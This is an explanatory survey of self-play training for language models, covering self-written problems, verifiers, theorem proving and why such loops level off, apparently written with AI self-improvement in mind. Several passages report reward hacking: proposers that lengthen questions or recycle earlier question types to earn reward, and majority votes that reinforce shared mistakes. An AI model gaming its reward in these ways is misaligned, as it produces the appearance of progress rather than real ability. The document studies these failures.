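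The questions seemed to get harder, but some of the apparent difficulty may have been bad marking, which is also one likely cause of the decline. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, the solver's accuracy drops sharply each time it receives a fresh set of questions. Harder questions could cause that drop, but so could a worse answer key, and R-Zero's key did get worse. The accuracy of its majority-vote answers fell from 79% to 63%, according to *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). When the majority answer was wrong, a solver lost reward for answering correctly.

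### Bugs in real software

Absolute Zero and R-Zero create problems from what the model already knows. Wei and colleagues doubt that this can improve a model very much. They note that a person alone with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language and still know little of what real software contains. They therefore gave their model real code repositories to break and repair.

As proposer, the model explores a repository, works out how to run its tests, and creates a bug by deleting code or undoing an old change. It also weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the original code passed, that the broken code fails, and that every altered file contributes to the failure. As solver, the same model receives the broken code and the test changes it must satisfy, then tries to repair the code. Failed repairs can become new bugs, since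 they often contain the kinds of mistakes programmers make.

The reward for a valid bug works like Absolute Zero's, with a penalty if all attempts succeed or all fail. Wei and colleagues say the best success rate to target is around 0.2. They started from Meta's Code World Model, which has 32 billion weights, and trained it for 150 steps on 512 processors. Of these, 448 generated attempts and 64 updated the weights, so most of the compute went into producing practice, as it had for AlphaZero.

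Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout the run, the model scored higher than a version trained on human-written issues and tests. The benchmarks describe each issue in ordinary language, while the model had practised only on bugs specified by tests, so its skill carried over to a somewhat different task.

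Wei and colleagues describe the bugs as increasingly complex, but success rates also depend on the solver's changing ability, so they don't measure how much harder the bugs became. A model that trained only on repairing bugs from earlier runs did worse than one that kept writing new ones. This is evidence that a changing supply of problems helps, though the repair-only model also got no practice writing bugs, which teaches something about how software works. Scores rose steadily over the run, which is evidence of sustained improvement but not of acceleration.

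### Questions from documents

SPICE draws on 20,000 documents instead of code. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer the passage supports, and the solver must answer without seeing the passage. Both roles share the same weights, but the document gives the proposer information the solver lacks. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's eight attempts succeed.

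The questions changed during training. Early on, a passage about the solar system led to a question asking for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. Later, the same passage led to a question about an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses. The solver had to notice that the planet's moon and star must look equally large in the sky, and use this to calculate the distance to the star.

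Liu and colleagues also measured the changes in the proposer and the solver separately. They tested the solver from training step 200 on questions from successively later versions of the proposer, up to step 640. Its success rate fell from 55% to 35%, and because the solver was always the same, the questions must have become harder for it. When they gave questions from the step-200 proposer to later solvers, the success rate rose from 55% to 85%. These tests are much stronger evidence than longer answers or a changing success rate. They show that a model can write harder questions as it trains while getting better at answering the old ones.

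SPICE raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on eleven tests from 35.8 to 44.9, and improved both mathematics and general reasoning. When Liu and colleagues removed the documents, the average reached only 40.7. The model improved steadily through training with the documents, but the total gain doesn't show that later steps brought more than earlier ones.

SPICE's advantage over other methods depends partly on who makes the comparison. Liu and colleagues put it 2.4 points ahead of R-Zero on the 8-billion Qwen3 model. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) later put it only 0.1 points ahead in *Learning What to Practice*, but they used a slightly different set of tests and took their SPICE scores from another paper. They also warn that self-written questions can grow longer while performance stalls, for instance because the proposer adds more story but nothing new to work out.

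### Fifteen rounds of optimisation problems

Deciding how much of each product a factory should make with limited labour and materials is an optimisation problem. Specialised software can find the best plan once somebody has translated the situation into equations. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to do this translation. A proposer writes a story describing the problem, the equations and the code that calls the software. A solver is given only the story and writes its own equations and code, and the software checks whether they give the same best value as the proposer's.

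The proposer's problems are judged mainly by their structure. A problem must have a best solution, the proposer's own code must find it, and the conditions should interact, so that adding duplicate conditions brings no benefit. After each of the fifteen rounds, the program also has the solver try the new problems several times. It throws out any that the solver always or never gets right, and labels the rest hard if at most 25% of attempts succeed, medium if up to 75% do, and easy above that. Half of the solver's training problems come from the hard group.

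These labels measure difficulty for the current solver. A problem that was hard in round two may be easy by round ten, and the program relabels stored problems as the solver trains on them. If the proposer keeps filling the hard group while the solver improves, its problems must be getting harder, but the labels don't show by how much. Measuring the increase would require a fixed solver, like the one Liu and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues show that the proposer's code became more reliable over the rounds, even when they trained only the solver. This supports the idea that better problem-solving makes a model better at writing valid problems.

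The finished model, which started from the 8-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3, averaged 81.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for the general-purpose release of the same size. The gap is large for a system trained without curated problems, but final scores cannot show whether the fifteenth round added more than the first.

### How much the choice of difficulty matters

If harder problems drive the loop, careful control of difficulty should make a large difference, but the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues compared proposer rewards in SPICE, their document system. Absolute Zero's reward led to an average score of 40.7, R-Zero's to 43.6 and their own to 44.9, so aiming for middling difficulty helped. A more capable proposer evidently does not guarantee better practice. When a much stronger model, with 32 billion weights, wrote the questions without adapting to the solver,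 the 8-billion-weight solver gained 2.6 points, compared with 5.7 from SPICE.

Other experiments found smaller effects. When Zhao and colleagues left Absolute Zero's proposer untrained, the system's score fell by only 1.4 points. In the software-bug experiments, Wei and colleagues tried rewarding the proposer for any valid bug, however easy or hard, and the system did almost as well as with the full reward. They suspect that a success rate measured over eight attempts is too noisy to teach a proposer what makes a bug difficult. Bugs that are too easy or too hard also waste effort but do no harm.

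Training the proposer mattered more in the optimisation experiments, where leaving it out lowered performance by 6.5 points. But Jiang and colleagues found that rewarding good structure worked better than rewarding a target success rate, so variety and validity may matter as much as difficulty. This slightly weakens the argument based on harder problems, because a proposer can keep writing harder problems that give the solver little of what it needs.

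### What developers have disclosed

Large companies are interested in this kind of training. Researchers at Meta worked on SPICE and the software-bug experiments, and R-Zero came largely from Tencent. But these were research projects on models with at most 32 billion weights, and we can't tell from them how the companies train their main products.

Some developers of open-weight models have described related methods. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes an agent that writes a simple task, along with a solution and a program to check it, and then makes the task harder step by step. The company generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts for training. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes using models to generate tools, tasks and marking criteria. In both cases, existing models helped write practice material for a new one, which connects the training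 loop to the research loop.

Developers of the strongest closed models publish much less about where their training tasks come from. To determine whether gains are accelerating, researchers would need to compare how much each new model gains from problems its predecessor wrote, across several generations and with equal training compute. A list of model-written tasks would not be enough.

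## How answers are checked when no human supplies them

The problems a model writes for itself come without answers. To learn from them, the model needs a verifier that still works when the problems become too hard for people to mark and for the model to solve reliably. One candidate is the model itself, since checking an answer often seems easier than finding one, as with a sudoku that may take an hour to solve but a minute to check.

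### When a model can learn from its own judgement

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap, a measure of how much accuracy a model could gain by learning from its own scoring of its answers. Let *J*(*f*) be the accuracy of a model *f*, averaged over a set of questions and the answers the model might give to each. The model scores its own answers, and a filter favours those with good scores. The filtered model, *f*′, gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability proportional to *f*(*y*|*x*) × *w*(*x*, *y*), where *f*(*y*|*x*) is the original model's probability of giving that answer and the weight *w* depends on the score. In the simplest case, *w* is 1 for answers the model accepts and 0 for the rest. The gap is *J*(*f*′) − *J*(*f*), the accuracy the model would gain if it learned to answer exactly as *f*′ does.

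Suppose a model attempts one question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then judges its own answers, accepting 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, which leaves 32 right and 18 wrong. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 32/50, or 64%, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however strict it was.

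The same example shows why a second round may add nothing. Once the model has learned to give right and wrong answers in the same proportions as those 50, 36% of its answers are still wrong, and its judge accepts the wrong ones along with the right ones. If its judgement has not changed, the filter removes nothing and accuracy stays at 64%. Further progress depends on whether training has also made the model a better judge.

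Song and colleagues had models of many sizes answer school and competition mathematics questions repeatedly and then score their own answers. They measured the gap between a model's usual accuracy and its accuracy when only the answers it scored well were kept. As a share of the model's original error rate, this gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. On factual trivia it was close to zero, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On Sudoku, filtering raised the accuracy of a model with 72 billion weights by 16.99 points, from 8.82% to about 26%. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of judging and training, the gains ran out after two or three rounds.

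The argument from harder problems also depends on the gap persisting as difficulty rises. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests this with puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who. A model with 4 billion weights improved through self-training on puzzles with two or three characters, but unless it received the true answers, it struggled to give itself good enough feedback to reach puzzles with six to eight. A model with 1 billion weights often changed right answers to wrong ones when correcting itself, while models with 12 billion or more came closer to the results of training on true answers. Self-judgement therefore improves with model size, but self-training doesn't make a model bigger.

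### Stronger and weaker verifiers

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from most to least reliable: proof checkers, code execution, trained models acting as judges, and signals from inside the model, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers. The table separates votes among a model's answers from self-assessment because a vote at least compares several attempts.

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | How a bad answer can pass |
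|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows from the axioms | The formal statement doesn't mean what its writer intended |
| Running code against tests | The program works on the tested inputs | The tests miss the faulty case |
| Another model as judge | The answer resembles ones that earned high ratings | The answer plays to the judge's biases |
| Majority vote | The model gives this answer most often | The model keeps making the same mistake |
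| The model's own opinion | The model finds the answer convincing | The misconception behind the answer also hides the error |

A verifier's place in this order depends on who supplies its parts. *Learning to Solve and Verify* describes Sol-Ver, in which one model writes both programs and the tests for them, and each skill helps the other improve. If a model wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year, it might write a function that counts 1900 as a leap year and a test that expects the same. The code would pass because the interpreter runs the test correctly, but the test contains the same error as the function.

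Demonstrated self-improvement broadly follows the ranking. AlphaZero learned from exact game results and became superhuman. Models that practised on executable programs or real software bugs improved over whole training runs, whereas R-Zero, which relied on votes, peaked within a few rounds as the voted answers became less accurate. At the bottom of the ranking, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work ten times without outside information. New content per revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single outside check at the third round led them to produce more new content again.

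Chen and colleagues rightly call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Code and mathematics have strong verifiers, but they also have plentiful pretraining data, clear benchmarks and practice that takes few resources, any of which could help a loop succeed. A controlled test would train the same model on the same problems and change only the verifier. The puzzle experiments come close, because true answers were available and the smaller models did worse without them.

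### How a vote can reward a shared error

Majority voting works well when the right answer is already the model's most likely one. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the majority of 11 attempts is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, adding attempts makes the majority more consistently wrong. It is right about 25% of the time with 11 attempts and 2% with 101.

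A car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 40 km/h, because it spends twice as long on the slow leg, but the tempting answer is 45. Suppose that in ten attempts a model answers 45 five times, 40 three times, and something else twice. The vote marks 45 as correct. Each attempt with that answer then scores half a point above the group's average, and each attempt with the right answer, 40, scores half a point below it. Training on these scores makes 45 more common, so its lead grows in the next vote.

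The proposer's reward is misleading too. Half the attempts agree with the official answer, so the problem appears to have a success rate of exactly one half, which earns the full reward under R-Zero's formula. A question that reliably triggers a misconception can therefore look like ideal practice material. Filtering out questions with little agreement removes many confusing problems, but not this one.

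Chen and colleagues report the same weakness in systems that use a model's confidence as its reward. The mistakes the model is most sure of get the largest rewards, so training reinforces them first.

### Theorem proving as the best case

Formal mathematics avoids this trap. Lean is a language in which people and programs can write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small trusted program, its kernel, checks every step, so a proof that no person understands is as easy to trust as a textbook exercise. A proposer, here usually called a conjecturer, can write false statements without corrupting the training, because nobody can prove them and they only waste attempts.

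The usual way to train a prover is expert iteration, in which the model attempts a fixed list of theorems, trains on the proofs that pass, and tries again. Progress stalls when the remaining theorems are too hard. In an experiment in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a prover at that stage made 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements and only 131 were correct, so almost all the compute produced no proofs to train on.

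The Self-play Theorem Prover uses the same model as both prover and conjecturer. The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in the proof, and writes a related statement. For example, given 1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)² for *x* between 0 and 1, it conjectured that 1 + *x*ⁿ ≤ (1 + *x*)²ⁿ for every positive whole number *n*. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and each unproved theorem on the original list. It trains on correct proofs of statements it proves less than half the time. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, provided the proof used the lemma. Further filters remove needlessly long statements and keep the mix of topics close to that of the unproved theorems.

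At least 47% of the conjectures were provable, so the prover had plenty to learn from. After 48 rounds, 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, it had proved 28.5% of the about 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook. The previous best was 13.2%, from a different model trained by expert iteration, but self-play also did much better than expert iteration when both started from the same model. LeanWorkbook contains many mistranslated statements that cannot be proved, and Dong and Ma estimated from a hand-checked sample that the best possible score is between 39% and 69%.

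Even a perfect checker takes time to run. Before Dong and Ma began penalising slow proofs, Lean took twice as long to verify proofs on their machines as the model took to write them.

Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that over long runs, a conjecturer rewarded only for difficulty came to produce long either-or statements that were hard to prove and taught little. Their system, SGS, gives the conjecturer a specific unsolved problem and has it write an easier, related one. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the guide, scores each conjecture for relevance and clarity. This check on usefulness is weaker than the proof checker's check on truth, and it relies on some human help, since Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after repeatedly inspecting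 bad conjectures.

They ran SGS on 3,323 problems for more than 230 rounds and fitted its progress with the curve

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)ᴮ)

where *C* is the number of attempts, *R*₀ the starting share of problems solved, *A* the share the curve approaches in the long run, *C*mid the point at which half the eventual gain has arrived, and *B* how sharply the curve rises. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, and SGS's ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds the model, which has 7 billion weights, had solved more of the problems than a prover from the same family with 671 billion weights solved in four attempts each. When Bailey and colleagues froze the conjecturer, the solver soon mastered everything it wrote and progress slowed, which is good evidence that the problems need to change as the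 solver improves.

These curves flatten, but any curve would eventually flatten on a fixed list of problems, so they don't show whether a prover with an endless supply of theorems would keep improving. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives conditions under which the supply would not run out. It models theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves at random along the links is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. The result depends on assumptions about what a trained prover can do. It also measures only the number of theorems proved, which a prover could double many times with minor variations while becoming only slightly more able.

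### AlphaProof's practice on variants

DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with a tree search like AlphaZero's, in which each move is a step in a Lean proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learned. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them because each was a precise statement to prove or disprove. Training favoured statements that AlphaProof had solved on some but not all recent attempts.

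When AlphaProof still could not solve a problem, it practised on variants. Gemini wrote simplifications, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogies of the target problem, then used promising variants as seeds for more, until there were hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trained on the variants and the target together, with Lean checking every proof. The table shows the share of problems solved in two sets, one of past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and one from the Putnam undergraduate competition. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

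| Average compute per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Practice let AlphaProof solve many problems that search alone had not, and it kept finding new solutions throughout the run, but with diminishing returns. On the IMO problems, the first 50 TPU-days added 10.2 points and the next 450 added 4.4, so each later TPU-day added about a twentieth as much as each earlier one. On the Putnam problems, it added about a fifth as much. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems it attempted, after two to three days of practice on each, and failed on both combinatorics problems.

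AlphaProof is only a partial example of a self-feeding loop, because Gemini wrote the problem variants and did not get better at writing them as AlphaProof improved. Practice on the variants also trained a specialist copy of the network to solve particular target problems.

AI systems have since solved major open problems with proofs that computers have checked, which shows that machine-checked reasoning can reach the research frontier. How much self-written problems contributed is much less clear, because the leading developers disclose little about the problems they use to train their strongest models. Practice on self-written problems may have been decisive, or human-written problems and scale may explain most of the success.

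### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about how reinforcement learning produces these results. It might teach a model to solve problems it could never have solved before, or it might make the model more consistent at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. In the second case, pretraining would limit how far the loop could improve the model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish the two with a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. Suppose a base model, which has not had reinforcement learning, solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at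 each problem, however, the base model's expected score is 96% and the trained model's is 50%.

They found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest school problems it solved and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve. Andrew Zhao, who co-wrote the paper, also led the self-training work on Absolute Zero.

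Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied the following month in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of problems that included logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed, however many attempts the base model was given. The improvement was greatest where the base model had been weakest, but on some mathematics tests the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or shrank.

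Work from 2026 suggests that models can gain new abilities when their practice includes suitable stepping stones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a graded sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, SGS solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in roughly 1,200 attempts at each. The comparison somewhat favours SGS, since it ran for twice as many attempts and the problems were chosen because ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to solve them. But SGS also beat repeated sampling from the starting model on the full set of problems, so extra attempts alone don't explain its lead.

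The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If a model gets each step of a ten-step proof right one time in ten, it will find the whole proof once in ten billion attempts, which in practice means never. If training on easier problems raises its reliability on each step to 90%, it will find the proof 35% of the time. It can now find a proof that was out of the base model's reach, even though the base model could sometimes get each step right. Becoming more reliable on simple problems can therefore enable a model to solve long ones, which is how harder problems are supposed to help. Yue and colleagues' results show that this doesn't happen automatically when a model trains on a fixed set of problems.

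### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

Most work that matters, including much of AI research, has no proof checker. Self-training on checkable problems could still help if it teaches general habits, such as breaking a task into parts or noticing a contradiction. Encouragingly, Absolute Zero improved at mathematics after practising only on programs, and Dong and Ma found that retraining a model on conjectures it had written added 2–3 points on theorems from other collections. But in both cases the skills transferred from one checkable task to another.

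Transfer to uncheckable tasks is harder to measure. If a model trained on proofs starts writing essays that a judge model prefers, the essays may be better, or they may only match the judge's preferences. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models tend to favour their own outputs when they revise them. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs, in which self-revision mostly improved fluency and style. Faithfulness to the original, which is harder to judge from the translation alone, improved by a smaller amount and less consistently.

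Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a verifier may not need to be perfect, because people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own answers imperfectly. They also note that models that grade ordinary written mathematics have improved quickly. The example with a 24-point gap shows that an imperfect verifier can support learning, but it must keep getting better as the work gets harder. Human learners also have teachers, colleagues and failed experiments to correct them.

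The uncheckable skill most relevant to the research loop is deciding which ideas deserve an experiment. Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste as an open question for systems like AlphaProof, which work within an existing library of concepts. Chen and colleagues cite SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 proposals for research that expert reviewers had already rated for soundness. Twelve leading models consistently judged the proposals too favourably. Running the experiment would eventually expose a bad proposal, but that can take weeks and a lot of compute, whereas Lean can check a proof in seconds.

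## Why self-generated training levels off

A reliable verifier marks a model's answers correctly, but it can't ensure that the model still has something to learn from the problems, which is the third claim in the argument from harder problems. In published experiments, self-training usually improves performance for a few rounds, after which performance levels off or declines. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes two mathematics models that trained repeatedly on answers they had labelled themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Later rounds added little or lowered the scores.

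Researchers have offered several explanations, and more than one may be true of the same experiment.

### Measuring what is left to learn

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), Liu, Qi and colleagues, who are not the SPICE team, argue that loops stall when new data holds nothing more the model can learn. To test this, they needed a measure that separates patterns from noise. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information, doesn't do this. It measures how unpredictable data is, so a page of coin tosses can score higher than a page of algebra.

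They used a measure called epiplexity, which Marc Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026. It starts from the idea that a description of some data has two parts: a model that captures the patterns, and a record of whatever the model fails to predict. Among all the models *P* that a learner can run with its limited size and computing time, the best is the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)]

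where |*P*| is the length of the model in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data *X* with the model's help. Epiplexity is the length of this best model. The sequence "ababab" needs only a tiny model and leaves nothing over. Coin tosses also need only a tiny model, because they have no pattern, but they leave everything over. Both therefore have low epiplexity. A large set of algebra solutions has high epiplexity for a learner able to find the rules behind it, but to a weaker learner the same text may look random.

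In practice, Liu and colleagues trained a solver on the data and added up how much better it became at predicting each token:

Σ (log 1/*P*ᵢ(*Z*ᵢ) − log 1/*P*ₘ(*Z*ᵢ))

Here *P*ᵢ(*Z*ᵢ) is the probability the solver assigned to token *Z*ᵢ just before training on it, and *P*ₘ(*Z*ᵢ) is the probability it assigned at the end. If the probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2, the number of bits needed to record the token falls from 3 to 1, which adds 2 bits to the total. A coin toss takes 1 bit to record both before and after training, so it adds nothing, and neither does a token the solver could already predict. A solver that trains for long enough can memorise even coin tosses. To limit this, the researchers held back a tenth of the data and took the measurement at the point in training where the whole description was shortest.

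### Rising rewards in the coding experiment

Liu and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's method on a model with 3 billion weights for nine rounds and measured the epiplexity, or learnable information, of each round's tasks. On abduction tasks, where the solver must find an input that produces a given output, the solver's reward rose from 0.147 to 0.941. The epiplexity of these tasks was about 49,000 bits in both the first and last rounds, with a peak of 183,000 in between. For induction tasks, it fluctuated between about 76,000 and 460,000 bits.

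Rising rewards are therefore poor evidence that a loop is producing more to learn. It is less clear whether a shortage of learnable information caused the stall. For each kind of task, the readings cluster around two levels with almost nothing in between, which may partly be an effect of the measurement. A small change in the data could shift the point in training at which a reading is taken, and so move the reading from one level to the other. Within the upper cluster, the induction readings even rose slightly, from 459,000 to 474,000. Liu and colleagues call the experiments diagnostic, and caution that the measure is new and that some learnable information does not help with the task.

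A second experiment gives more support to the argument from harder problems. Three models wrote tasks, and solvers with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion weights trained on them. The stronger models wrote tasks that held more learnable information. Larger solvers extracted more of this information up to a certain size, but beyond that they extracted less, apparently because the largest ones memorised the tasks instead of finding the patterns.

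### What further training does

A simpler measure compares each round with the one before. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, train a small language model on the questions and answers from the previous round, then test how well it predicts the new ones. Their learnable information gain for round *t* is

*C*ₜ = ℓ(*D*ₜ) − ℓ(*D*ₜ₋₁)

where ℓ is the small model's average prediction cost per token and *D*ₜ is the data from round *t*. If the small model needs 1.2 bits per token for the old data and 1.5 for the new, the gain is 0.3. If the new data is more of the same, the gain is zero. When the small model fits the old data perfectly, *C*ₜ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, plus the change in entropy. Random noise would also raise the score, so despite its name, the measure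 tracks novelty more than learnability.

Wang and colleagues ran a bare self-training loop for fifteen rounds on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, checking its answers against the correct ones. The gain reached zero in round three. Accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked at 43.0% in round four and fell to 28.9% by round fifteen. Accuracy also rose and then fell with a Llama model and in a test on programming problems. In both cases, the gain fell to a low level one round before accuracy peaked.

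The later rounds made the model's solutions less varied. Given eight attempts per problem, it solved 75.4% of 500 test problems at its peak but 55.6% after round fifteen. The average number of different correct methods it found per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Wang and colleagues attribute this to self-distillation, in which a model learns to copy a trimmed version of its own output.

The trimming comes partly from sampling the model's answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely by raising each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling. Suppose the first token of a solution decides which of three methods the model uses, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Sampling at this temperature produces them 81%, 14% and 5% of the time. If the model learns to match its samples and the program repeats the process, the proportions become 91%, 7% and 2%, so the rarest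 method is disappearing even though all three may be correct.

Narrowing is probably only part of the explanation. A model that settled on its most common correct method should succeed more often on a single attempt, but this one succeeded less often. The training algorithm can also make a model worse. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion weights rose from 25% to 81% on competitive programming in 50 steps of a basic form of reinforcement learning, then fell to nearly zero by step 200, even though the training tasks and objective had not changed.

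### Problems that stop varying

A proposer can keep earning rewards by writing variations on the same problem. R-Zero discourages this by penalising near copies within a batch, but *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two ways around the penalty. The proposer can return to a type of question from an earlier round, since the penalty covers only the current batch. It can also change the setting but keep the same reasoning, so that a question about two trains becomes one about two swimmers. R-Diverse therefore keeps a memory of earlier rounds and compares questions by the skills they require.

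In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found that most of the loss of variety in R-Zero happened between the first and second rounds. Measures of repeated wording barely changed, so they did not reveal the loss. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the questions from a proposer with 8 billion weights fell within the intended range of difficulty. Dineen and colleagues contrast this with games, whose rules ensure that a position is hard only if it demands good strategy. Questions in ordinary language have no such rules, so a proposer can learn which templates make the solver's answers disagree without learning what makes a question hard.

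One remedy, a form of dropout, forbids the proposer to use a random 15% or 25% of its tokens in each batch, apart from a few needed for formatting. Because the forbidden set keeps changing, the proposer cannot settle on fixed phrases. The solver with 8 billion weights started at an average score of 38.9. After five rounds, it reached only 39.4 with ordinary self-play, but 43.8 when a quarter of the proposer's tokens were forbidden.

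The average gain is less reliable than it looks. More than four-fifths of it came from three small competition tests with wide margins of error, and the score on a larger mathematics test fell by 1.8 points. For the model with 4 billion weights, forbidding 15% of tokens raised the score by only a point, and forbidding 25% lowered it.

A separate test of the questions gives better evidence. Dineen and colleagues kept only the questions whose answers an outside model confirmed, then trained a fresh model with 4 billion weights on them. It averaged 41.3 with the dropout questions and 38.2 with the ordinary ones, so training on the more varied questions did help more. But the share of the proposer's answers that were correct still fell in every version of the experiment, from 56–81% in the first round to roughly 32–39% in the last.

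Larger recent models also produce limited variety when they are given no examples. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 queries each and calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds a set contains. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. A pool of just 175 seed instructions scored 20.0, and new queries generated from the whole pool scored 29.1.

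The solver's answers can also become too uniform. Bailey and colleagues found that the solver's attempts at a problem then tend to all succeed or all fail, which can leave the problem-writer with too little training signal.

### Proposers that exploit their reward

A proposer can earn its reward by writing long, convoluted questions, because these lower a solver's success rate whether or not they require better reasoning. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* found this in R-Zero. A measure of the questions' variety, based on pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered only because the questions became much longer and so contained more word pairs.

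The later questions were harder for a fixed model to answer, which *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* attributes mainly to length. Harder questions are normally good evidence that a proposer has improved, but the fixed-solver test that supported SPICE can mislead unless researchers also check why the questions became harder.

Self-generated training can also drift. Without human examples to correct them, a model's errors shape the questions and answers it generates next, which reinforce those errors. The paper's remedy, R-Few, supplies between 1% and 5% of a collection of 232,000 human-labelled questions. The proposer sees up to five of these when it writes a question, and the solver trains on the human-labelled questions alongside the generated ones. With 5% of the collection, a model with 8 billion weights averaged 56.7, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the full collection.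 With 1%, it averaged 55.1. The length and variety of the generated questions stayed steady, but the paper says only that R-Few "delays the performance plateau".

Human examples can also limit how far a model improves. A method called SPIN trains a model to tell human answers from its own. As the two become more alike, the training objective flattens and the model can drift in any direction. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that SPIN's scores peaked in the second round and then fell. They corrected the objective and proved that the new version converges stably to the distribution of human answers. This fixed target solves the instability but leaves no room for gains that keep growing.

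### What the task filter lets in

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separate two parts of a self-play system that usually change together: the filter that selects the solver's practice tasks and the reward for its answers. Their solver predicts what a Python program will print. A strict filter admits a program only if it runs and prints the same result twice.

The experiments varied the rewards for both the solver and the proposer. The solver earned its reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged against either the true output or an output the proposer supplied as correct. The table shows final accuracy on the task, which started at about 14%.

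| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Strict filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outputs | True outputs | 71% | 0.2% |
| True outputs | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Its own claims | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Its own claims | True outputs | not tested | 0.6% |

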